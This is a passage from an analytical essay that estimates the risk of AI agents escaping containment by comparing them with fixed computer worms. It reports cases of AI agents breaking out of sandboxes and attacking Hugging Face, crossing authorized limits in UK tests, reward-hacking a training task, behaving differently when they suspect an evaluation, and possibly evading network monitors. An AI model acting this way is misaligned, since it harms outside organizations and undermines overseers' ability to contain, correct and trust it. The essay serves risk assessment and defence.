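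Together with Anthropic's four incidents, these cases show that models from at least two companies sometimes exceed the limits set for them. They are weaker evidence that agents can get past a block. Anthropic's models were online because of a misconfiguration, so they had no block to get past. Nextgov does not report what the British agent did after the maintainer refused, which would be more informative.

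Mario Vuksan writes in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that the July case set off a "wave of disclosures" over the summer. Incidents may not have become more common then. Once the Hugging Face break-in was public, other organizations had a strong reason to search their own records. When OpenAI searched, it found behavior in earlier training runs that it had not noticed at the time. Other escapes may also have gone unnoticed, so the number of published cases is not a reliable measure of how often agents escape.

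## Raising a risk estimate because AI agents adapt

Closing escape routes helped keep past harm small. Without a reliable count of escapes, the case for a higher risk estimate rests on the argument that this will work less well against a system that can find new routes. We can calculate the size of this difference if we assume some numbers.

How often blocks already failed limits how much an agent's ability to adapt can raise the risk. An agent that always gets past blocks makes failure twenty times as likely if they used to fail one time in twenty, but only twice as likely if they already failed half the time. The filters against Slammer came too late to matter, so getting around them would have made almost no difference.

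### Counting routes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders close each route with probability 0.95, and that their success on one route has no bearing on their success on another. The chance that they close all of a system's *n* routes is

0.95^n

If defenders miss one route in 20, their chance of blocking every route is 95% for one route, 77% for five and 36% for twenty. To get back to 95% against twenty routes, they would have to miss only about one in 390.

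A fixed program can also have many routes, but the number doesn't grow during an outbreak. Suppose an agent finds two new routes a day on average, at random times, and each has a 0.05 chance of being open. Open routes then turn up at a rate of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a day, and the chance that containment lasts *t* days is

e^(−0.1t)

This is 0.90 for one day, 0.50 for seven days and 0.05 for thirty. (If the agent finds exactly two routes every day, the seven-day figure is 0.95^14 = 0.49.) A sandbox holding for one day is therefore weak evidence that it will hold for a month.

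We cannot estimate real rates from the July incident, because it was one escape by a group of tens of thousands of agents. The risk also depends on how many agents there are and whether they find different routes. At the same invented rates, ten agents that all find different routes have a 37% chance of staying contained for a day, while ten that keep finding the same routes are no harder to contain than one.

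Large software is unlikely to run out of routes soon. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds a great many, but probably not that one. Anderson puts the defender's total at 100,000 bugs and the chance of a match at 10%. His own inputs give 10,000 bugs and 1%, so the slip understates his point:

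10,000,000 hours of testing / 1,000,000,000 hours per bug = 0.01

A thousand agents testing at the attacker's speed would do his year's work in an hour. The defender can run agents too, and if both sides use similar models they may find the same bugs, which would help the defender. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organization GovAI, leave open whether the two sides would find the same bugs. Automation may make their discoveries more alike, but differences in models and prompts may keep them different. AI also speeds up installing patches less than it speeds up finding bugs or writing patches. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of common software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months, so many machines remain vulnerable to a known bug in the meantime.

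### One measure against every route

The containment figures depend most on the assumption that defenders succeed or fail on each route independently. If instead 95 organizations in 100 closed every route and the other five closed none, defenders would still close 95% of routes, but containment would hold 95% of the time whether the agent had one route or twenty. Real defenses probably lie between these extremes, since an administrator who neglects one weakness is likely to neglect others.

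A single measure that closes every route also makes the number of routes less important. Cutting a site's connections did this to the Morris worm. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a measure works 90% of the time, and that defenders go back to closing routes one at a time when it fails. The chance of containment is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95^n

| Routes | Containment, closing routes separately (illustrative) | Containment, with the shared measure as well (illustrative) |
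|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 97.7% |
| 20 | 36% | 93.6% |

Going from one route to twenty now lowers the chance of containment by 6 percentage points instead of 59.

Shared measures can be less drastic than cutting connections. Anderson notes that if half of a product's dangerous bugs were stack overflows, a common type of memory error, a new compiler might remove them all. Halstead and Righetti point out that modern security software can react when a device scans a network or sends large numbers of packets, regardless of which weakness let the intruder in. But they are discussing worms with fixed behavior, and an agent that understood what triggers this software could slow down to avoid setting it off.

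Shared measures also have to come in time. At the invented rate of 0.1 open routes a day, people who cut every connection after one day have a 90% chance of acting before the agent gets out, but waiting a week lowers that chance to 50%. OpenAI's shutdown came more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, but it worked because the agents were running on the company's own computers. It would not have stopped an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built did on its test network.

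The simple model also leaves out the agent's own failures. If an agent can use only half of the open routes it finds, its chance of staying contained for a week rises from 50% to 70%. Its failed attempts may also alert the defenders, who would then close later routes more reliably.

### Chance and opponents

An agent that looks for an open route is a different kind of threat from a storm or a faulty disk, and engineers have long treated the two separately. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), contrast "Murphy's computer" with "Satan's". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that a program for Murphy's computer must keep working despite random errors and mistakes. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an intelligent opponent, and it gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment."

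One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a British bank whose cash cards carried the customer's encrypted PIN, with nothing to link it to the account number. A criminal found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. A scratched or faulty card would almost never produce another customer's valid account number, so the machines could have run for years without exposing the weakness.

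Such flaws can go unnoticed even in very short programs. Anderson and Needham discuss security protocols of only a few messages, and report that a serious flaw in one was missed for twelve years and a flaw in another protocol, which Needham had helped design, for seventeen. A good record against random faults is therefore weak evidence of safety against anything that searches for flaws.

The type of threat also affects how defenders should spend their money. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find that defenders facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, while those facing an opponent should spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site.

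An invented example shows why. A disaster could do $100 million of damage at site A or $60 million at site B. Each million spent on a site prevents a million of damage there, and the budget is $60 million. If the threat is a storm that hits A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, the best plan is to spend everything on B:

expected loss = 0.3 × $100 million + 0.7 × $0 = $30 million

An opponent who sees this plan will attack A and do $100 million of damage. Spending $50 million on A and $10 million on B would limit the loss to $50 million at either site. A company that fixes only the weaknesses old worms used most often is following the storm plan. It will suffer less from similar worms, but an agent may find the weaknesses the company did not fix.

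Defenders often don't know which kind of threat they face. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, let *q* be the probability that an attacker adapts to the defenses:

expected loss = q × loss if the attacker adapts + (1 − q) × loss if it does not

In the two-site example, the storm plan has an expected loss of 100*q* + 30(1 − *q*) million dollars. This exceeds $50 million when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%, so planning for an opponent can make sense even when the threat is probably not one. Using data on 47 US urban areas, Shan and Zhuang similarly found that plans that assumed an adaptive attacker generally did better, even when the attacker was considerably more likely not to adapt.

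### Reckless agents as partial opponents

The adaptive attacker in Shan and Zhuang's model observes all the defenses and picks the target with the greatest expected loss. A reckless agent does not try to maximize loss and opposes only what blocks its task, so it behaves partly like an opponent and partly like chance.

When a sandbox or a login blocks an agent from its task, the agent looks for whatever the defenders missed, so it is reasonable to treat it as an opponent when estimating the probability of escape. The damage after an escape is often better modeled as random, because the agent isn't trying to cause the greatest loss. OpenAI's agents used their access at Hugging Face mainly to look for help with their test, though someone who wanted to hurt Hugging Face could have done far more damage with it.

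An agent's task can still bring it into conflict with a surprising number of people, including outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. The probability *q* therefore depends on the barrier as well as the agent. It might be close to 1 for a sandbox wall around an impossible task, and close to 0 for a backup system that the agent has no reason to touch.

An attacker may also respond to more defensive spending with either more effort or less, as a model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* shows. An AI agent might likewise search harder after a block, or it might give up. A defender who has only seen agents meet weak barriers does not know which response to expect from a strong barrier.

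### The limits of a clean record

Someone might accept all this and still point out that hundreds of programs have run out of control without causing a global catastrophe. A formula from medical statistics shows how much reassurance such a record can give. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons that if a complication has not happened in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the risk *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

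(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Suppose there have been 300 comparable incidents and no catastrophe. The upper limit on the risk is then 3/300, or 1% per incident. That is not negligible if incidents are common. At twenty incidents a year, a 1% risk per incident would mean an 18% annual chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18).

The 1% is a worst case, though. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson recommend 2/(5n) as a more realistic estimate, which gives about 0.13% for 300 incidents. The true risk could also be much lower, since a clean record is consistent with a risk close to zero.

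Both figures apply only to the reference class that produced them. If nearly all of the 300 incidents involved fixed programs, they put no limit on the risk from adaptive ones. If ten had involved systems that found new routes by themselves, the full equation would give an upper limit of 26% for such systems. The 3/n shortcut is unreliable for so few cases. Conficker resembles an agent more than most old worms do, because its author kept adapting it, but it is only one campaign.

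### Mixing fixed and adaptive cases

Suppose that half of future incidents involve fixed programs and half involve adaptive agents. The fixed half can keep the illustrative upper limit of 1%, but the adaptive half needs its own figure. If that figure is 5%, the overall risk per incident is up to

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

If it is 0.2%, the overall risk is up to

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.6%

The 5% and the 0.2% are both assumptions. In the first calculation, the clean record accounts for only half a percentage point of the 3%. Doubling the record to 600 incidents would lower the total only to 2.75%, so studying adaptive agents would improve the estimate more than collecting more incidents involving old worms. The 3% is also not a 95% upper limit for the mixture, because the 5% did not come from a record. Even if it had, Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several worst-case figures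 makes the result more pessimistic than any one of them.

The route calculations are not enough to find the missing figure, because they give the chance of an escape, and an escape may not lead to a catastrophe. If one escape in fifty led to a catastrophe (another invented number), an agent with twenty independent routes would have a 64% / 50 = 1.3% chance of causing one, compared with 5% / 50 = 0.1% for a program with a single route. The 1.3% figure depends on the assumption that an agent's escapes are as likely to end in catastrophe as a fixed program's, but they may be more or less likely.

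### Losses from deliberate worms

Past worms suggest how large the losses could be. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, and possibly up to $4 billion, and that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. They base the NotPetya figure mainly on a study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. They have less confidence in the WannaCry figure, which they extrapolated from costs at English hospitals.

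Both worms could have done much more damage. A researcher triggered WannaCry's kill switch within hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions would have cost around $100 billion, and they use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today. Extrapolating WannaCry's 1.2-hour doubling time for another 13 hours gives $3.9 trillion in damage. They consider this far too high because defenders would have responded and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers are infected. The $150 billion is about 0.2% of the world's economic output in 2017, a huge loss but far from a global catastrophe.

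Two data-damaging worms have caused at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, which Halstead and Righetti convert into a probability of about 13% a year. In 2025 they also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely a $10 billion worm would be in 2026 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful exploits such worms need. The median expert answered 41%, about 3.5 times the estimate without this AI help, and the median superforecaster answered 15%, about three times the estimate without it. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round.

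These probabilities concern deliberate misuse. Halstead and Righetti also leave out worms that can change their own code after release, so the increase comes from more people being able to build a fixed worm. The 41% is therefore not the chance of an accident with a reckless agent, and it applies only if AI has reached the level the survey described.

The damage estimates are more useful for accidents, since a wiped computer costs its owner about the same regardless of who or what wiped it. They probably overstate the damage from a typical accident, because the makers of these worms designed them to encrypt or destroy data, while a reckless agent would do so only as a by-product of its task. But the damage from a deliberate attack can also be partly accidental. NotPetya did great harm outside Ukraine, and survey respondents thought that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause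 massive damage by mistake. Such a case still counts as misuse because a person chose to launch the attack, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI chose to launch.

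## Lowering a risk estimate because AI agents adapt

An adaptive agent may also be less dangerous than a fixed program, as in the version of the mixture example where agents had a risk of 0.2%. Five arguments support a low figure, based on the agent's response to correction, its training, the resources that planning requires, the owner's ability to switch the agent off, and the people defending against it.

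### Telling an agent to stop

A worm responds only to the stop signals its author built in. WannaCry quit if a certain web address answered, and Morris meant most copies of his worm to quit when they met another copy. An AI agent reads ordinary language, so anyone who can get a message to it can tell it to stop or explain that the machine it is attacking belongs to a hospital, even if nobody planned for such a message.

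The agents of July 2026 already restrained one another. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their joint work, and that one agent's veto was enough to call off an email to a researcher. A person might have been able to use the same conventions, but OpenAI ended the runs from outside, so the incident doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed a person who used them.

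But an agent can understand a limit and still cross it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that the attack was outside their task. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the agent that invented online identities in the British test was Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic called its behavior severe. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the model was running without safety filters, but Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that new tests also found resistance to stopping the attack.

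Nine runs in 43 is 21%. If those 43 runs are among the 122 that Nextgov described, the other models acted without authorization in one run out of 79. The correction argument may therefore be sound for one model and poor for another from the same year.

An agent also has to accept the message as genuine. If agents obeyed every stranger who told them to stop, anyone could sabotage their work, so developers have a reason to make them wary of unknown senders. OpenAI plans more training to make its agents robust against messages that arrive over unverified channels, which should make it harder for one runaway agent to recruit others. But the same training might lead an agent to ignore a plea that a Hugging Face administrator left in a file on a hacked server, because that would also arrive over an unverified channel. An agent is more likely to accept a message from its own operator, but the operator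 has to notice the problem first.

### Training and prompting agents to respect limits

Most worms did not change after release, though Conficker's author could send new code to some infected machines. A developer can retrain an AI model, or change its behavior within minutes by giving it different instructions.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). In preliminary experiments with the harness and prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could fall below 1% of the baseline. Drops this large may not be typical, but instructions could plausibly have large effects, since stricter wording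 also nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating in one of the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

A hundredfold drop would have reduced the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to about seven. Those seven might well have failed, because the attackers relied heavily on one another's discoveries. But a single agent found the login details of 14 users, so even a low rate across tens of thousands of agents leaves some risk.

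OpenAI left its production safeguards off in July because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Other companies that test for dangerous abilities have the same reason to leave theirs off. When they do, the hundredfold reduction doesn't apply to the runs in which agents are most able to escape.

Changing the model itself may be more durable than changing its prompt. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

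Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newer model is also better at finding software vulnerabilities. An agent that makes fewer escape attempts may succeed in a larger share of them. For instance, if the chance of success per attempt had doubled, a thirteenfold drop in attempts would mean only a 6.5-fold drop in escapes.

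A more serious objection is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

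A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* the rate at which it crosses limits in those scenarios, and *b* the rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b

If *s* is 0.96 and the model never crosses a limit when it suspects a test, a measured rate of 3.1% is compatible with

b = 0.031 / 0.04 = 78%

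If suspicion makes no difference, *b* is also 3.1%. The 78% is an extreme case, and the 96% used to calculate it comes from a different test. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is one. Still, the measured rate alone cannot rule out a much higher rate in real use.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become more reckless. If it mistakes real computers for part of a test, it may see no harm in breaking into them, as happened with Anthropic's internal research model. Records of how often agents cross limits in ordinary use would be better evidence than another sandbox test, because they do not depend on convincing the model that a test is real.

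Training can also make behavior worse. OpenAI describes a training exercise in which an agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. The agent found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the original into its answer, and received a reward. During one training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, agents sent each other unauthorized messages at a roughly constant rate. But serious cases, such as passing on data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply, a change that a developer who counted only the messages would have missed.

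### The cost of planning

A fixed worm does no planning while it spreads. Slammer, a fixed worm that fitted into one packet, reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days, or about one every eight hours. It called a language model several times for each step of an attack.

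The contrast is real, but a ratio of these figures would be misleading. Slammer had about 75,000 targets on the open internet, while the adaptive worm could have reached at most 33. Slammer's targets also shared one flaw, whereas the machines on the test network had many different flaws. Slammer would have infected only the machines running the one program it exploited, and perhaps none. Its ten minutes also exclude the time its author spent planning and writing the attack.

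The adaptive worm probably looked faster in Guan and colleagues' test than it would be elsewhere, because the network was undefended and they provided a shared bank of GPUs. Other conditions made it look slower. The researchers counted a machine as taken over only when the worm had full administrator rights, which it did not strictly need to copy itself. They also used a fairly small model, and errors in the code it wrote caused 66% of its failed attempts to take over a machine. A model that programs better would lose less time to such errors.

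How the worm's growth changed over time may be more informative than how fast it spread. A worm like Code Red grows exponentially at first because every infected machine looks for others to infect. The adaptive worm grew roughly linearly from the start and then slowed, so its spread did not speed up in proportion to the number of copies. One possible reason is that copies reserved their targets and had few to choose from. The worm might have grown faster on a larger network, so the experiment doesn't show how it would spread with thousands of machines in reach.

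Computing power also limits where an adaptive worm can run its model. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs. Copies on the others had to send their queries to a machine that could run the model, and at first that machine was outside the network. Cutting the network's outside connections early could therefore leave the copies unable to plan, unless one of them had already taken over a machine with a GPU inside the network.

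Planning is getting cheaper, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the models read and $40 per million that they write. The price is lower than for the previous versions, and the new models write up to 30% faster. Suppose an agent reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 while breaking into one machine. The cost is

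2 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $24

That would buy very little of a human expert's time. A worm that runs on stolen computers costs its maker nothing per machine. A reckless agent usually spends its operator's money, so the operator can cap its budget to limit how long it searches. In July, OpenAI instead gave some agents far more computing time than its products allow.

An agent also doesn't need a new plan for every target. Wijk and colleagues recount that, at Hugging Face, one agent designed a dataset that made the company's servers reveal files, and hundreds of other agents were using the method within hours. An agent could go further and write an ordinary fixed worm, which would need planning only once and could then spread as fast as other fixed code. The argument that adapting takes resources is therefore strongest where every target is different.

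Whether an agent is slow enough to be safe depends on how quickly people respond. The Decoder reports that the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days:

17,600 actions / 60 hours ≈ 293 per hour

This is about one every twelve seconds, far slower than Slammer but much faster than a human intruder. Sources told Bloomberg that the attack took hours and would have taken a person weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. The adaptive worm took five days to reach half of its network, which would give an attentive administrator plenty of time to respond but would be little help to an organization that reviews its logs once a month.

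### Agents that their owner can switch off

Code Red spread to hundreds of thousands of computers with different owners, so nobody could turn them all off. OpenAI's agents accessed other companies' systems, but their weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's computers. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that someone could have walked up to those computers and "pulled the plug."

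A reckless agent has little reason to change this, because it is trying to finish its task and moving a very large model to another computer seldom helps with that. Its effort also tends to end when its run does. The message board was busiest on 11 July, and activity had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many runs had stopped and Hugging Face had closed its systems to the agents. By contrast, millions of machines were still infected with Conficker a year after its release.

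An owner has to know that an agent is running before they can switch it off. Axios, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, twelve days after they had escaped from the repaired sandbox. It reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but the leftover version turned up six days later. OpenAI therefore needed nine days from 20 July to find every copy, even on its own computers.

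OpenAI has since tried to shorten this delay. It now uses AI systems to monitor agents' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. At the average rate of the July attack, agents could take about 300 actions in that hour, compared with 17,600 in the whole attack.

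OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company reached that conclusion after learning what to look for. An earlier alert also helps only if staff are willing to stop valuable work on incomplete evidence, and in June they received an alert but let the test continue.

Another objection is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so no company can switch off every copy. The adaptive worm used such a model and did not depend on any single machine. In July, experts told Axios that open models would be able to repeat the attack within months, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, called removing the models' safeguards "trivial."

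This objection is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If a company runs an open-weight agent on its own server and the agent becomes reckless, the company can still turn off the server. That doesn't work if the agent has copied itself to machines the company does not control, or if the person running it does not want it to stop. Open weights make both self-copying and deliberate misuse easier, but a small business with an open model and a single server may work out how to shut its agent down more quickly than OpenAI did.

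Switching off agents does not remove the accounts, keys and programs they left behind, so people still have to find them. The stolen key that agents reused on 19 July was a signing key, which the server used to approve logins, so the agents could create new administrator logins at any time.

### Defenders who also adapt

Hugging Face had the July intrusion under control before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity. When OpenAI sent over the login details it had found on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

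Hugging Face's staff had to change their own plans while investigating the attack. They needed to give an AI model large amounts of real attack code, but the American models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from intruders. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own computers. The availability of open models therefore helped the defenders here, although it also weakens the off-switch argument.

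Many likely victims could not have done the same. Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and equipment to run a large model at short notice. A hospital might need to arrange help before an attack. Anthropic, for example, lets organizations that do defensive security work apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions than the public version.

Some defenses against an adaptive worm work without AI. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that isolating machines, dividing a network into sections, revoking login details and patching all still break the worm's paths, though it may survive the loss of its first server. Revoking a password can close many routes at once, because the copies in the experiment by Guan and colleagues shared every password they found. But surviving copies can attack a cleaned machine again,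 so defenders need to keep it isolated until the weakness is fixed.

Matsuoka also shows why isolation can have a large effect. A common measure of spread is the average number of new infections each existing one causes. In an example with assumed values, malicious instructions spread among two classes of system. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, but each kept infecting the other, which raised the combined figure to 1.092. Isolation and limits on what the instructions could leave behind lowered it to 0.381. After five rounds, 100 infections would lead to about 155 new ones per round at the higher figure and fewer than one at the lower:

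100 × 1.092^5 ≈ 155

100 × 0.381^5 ≈ 0.8

An adaptive worm could find a way across the barrier and push the average number of new infections per infected machine back up. The barrier can still work without stopping every infection, as long as it brings that average below one and keeps it there.

Revocation also has to cover every login the agents hold and any key they can use to make new ones. During the July attack, agents collected login details for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud services, its code storage and its internal messaging. Replacing only some of these would have left the agents able to use the rest. At OpenAI, agents held the signing key, so canceling the logins they had made would have achieved little until someone replaced the key, because they could have used it to make more.

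Investigating agents is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing to study the July incident, mostly to read transcripts. OpenAI provided the computing for free. A company that has to work out within hours what hundreds of agents have done would need similar resources much faster.

Defenders also adapted in the older incidents. Researchers predicted Conficker's domain names, and the Berkeley group found a step that blocked all of the Morris worm's routes. Their work helped limit the harm, so the old figure already reflects defenders adapting. Adaptation by defenders justifies a lower estimate only if they have improved more than the systems they face. Hugging Face's use of AI is some evidence that defenders have improved, but it comes from one capable organization facing agents that were not trying to cause the most damage.

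### Overlap between the arguments

The five arguments overlap, so halving the risk estimate for each one, to 1/32 of the original, would count some things twice. For example, a strict prompt works largely because the agent follows instructions, so an agent that breaks its limits under such a prompt is probably also more likely to ignore a message telling it to stop.

The off switch and the defenders overlap if both depend on the same alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm sounds in time in half of all incidents. After an alarm, the owner's shutdown works 90% of the time, and the victim's defenses independently work 90% of the time. If both rely on one alarm, the chance that at least one of them works is

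0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 49.5%

If each has its own alarm, and the two alarms are independent, each measure works 45% of the time, and the chance becomes

1 − 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 70%

Hugging Face had its own alarm in July, so it could act a week before OpenAI did. A victim that waited for OpenAI to warn it would have gained much less from its own defenses.

### A checklist for a particular deployment

The table lists the facts to check before lowering an estimate for a particular agent, and applies them to the agents of July 2026.

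| Argument | Facts that make it apply | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can accept correction | The operator can reach the agent through a channel it trusts, and this model usually stops when told to | The agents recognized limits, but most of those long active on the message board joined the attack |
| Training and prompts reduce the tendency to cross limits | The safeguards that worked in tests are switched on, and records of real use show similar rates | OpenAI had left its production safeguards off |
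| Planning is slow and costly | Targets differ enough to need separate plans, the operator caps the budget, and someone checks often enough to use the delay | Some budgets were very large, and agents shared their methods |
| The owner can switch the agent off | The model runs only on the owner's computers, and staff can find and stop every copy quickly | The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI took twelve days to connect it with the attack |
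| Defenders adapt too | Likely victims have their own alarms, can isolate machines and replace keys, and have an AI model that will analyze an attack | Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two and a half days |

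## Judging warnings about AI that cite runaway automation

Few warnings about AI include an estimate of how often agents get past a block, or how often they then stop. Most tell the story of a worm or a trading failure and go straight to a conclusion about AI, so the reader has to work out how much of that conclusion the story supports. Four checks help with this:

1. What does the writer say the case proves?
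2. Was the program's behavior fixed?
3. Does the step from the program to AI depend on adaptation? One way to tell is to imagine an AI system as rigid as the program. If the conclusion still follows, it doesn't depend on adaptation.
4. If it does depend on adaptation, does the writer say so and offer evidence that AI systems adapt?

A warning that fails the fourth check may still be right, but the case it cites is not a good reason to believe it.

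Writers cite runaway automation in three main ways. Some want to show that machines can do great harm without anyone intending it, and a fixed program is enough to prove that. Some draw a lesson about preparation, which usually applies to AI too, although a measure that stopped a fixed program may not stop an agent. Others use these cases to forecast an AI catastrophe, which requires separate evidence about what AI systems can do and are inclined to do.

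### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, who had worked on the wartime anti-aircraft predictor, published a warning of this kind 28 years before the Morris worm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

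One of Wiener's arguments is that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. If a bottle factory's program maximizes production, for example, the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, Knight Capital's engineers could change the router's software but didn't know what it was doing. The factory and the router are both fixed systems, so this argument does not depend on adaptation.

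Wiener's other argument concerns machines that learn. The simplest game-playing machines scored each possible move with fixed weights, so an opponent could learn how they played. Newer ones adjusted the weights based on past games, so a trick that had once beaten them might stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of training, a checkers program of this type could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

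That program is close to the line between grades 3 and 4. Its strategy could surprise its programmer, but it could only make legal checkers moves, so it had no way to stop anyone from quitting the game.

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known program of this kind. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener later credited him with a program that "learns, or at least appears to learn." Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

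The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from, while Wiener was asking whether people could foresee what it would do in time to intervene. Both could be right, since Samuel wrote the rules by which his program learned and could still lose to it. Foresight matters more to someone trying to contain a system, because knowing that an agent has no will doesn't help a defender who can't list the routes it could take.

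Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions also describes the attack on Hugging Face fairly well. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into another company, but they derived that aim from the aim of passing a test. His account is less convincing about the rules that lead from one aim to the other. A programmer wrote the rules of the checkers program, but much of a language model's behavior comes from training, and its developers may not know what rules it follows.

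Wiener passes the fourth check because he says that assumptions about older machines do not apply to machines that learn. His argument is weaker when he moves from checkers to nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles, and that a machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival. The checkers program is some evidence that such a machine would find strategies nobody expected, but not that governments would let a machine make the decision, which is a forecast about people.

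Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener described the dangers of machines as merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings." Wiener had therefore once held a view close to Samuel's. Samuel called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and wrote that events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified.

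By 1981 computers had done far more good than harm, but most of them ran fixed programs, so their record was weak evidence about machines that learn. Wiener's 1960 article contains a possible reply to arguments based on that record. A chess player who studies old games has to decide how far back to look, because older games become less relevant as chess theory develops. Anyone choosing a reference class for AI similarly has to decide which earlier machines are relevant. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness," since the word "machine" kept some people from asking what a particular machine could do.

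### Harm without malice

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is one of the most popular examples in writing about AI risk. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives a long summary of what happened.

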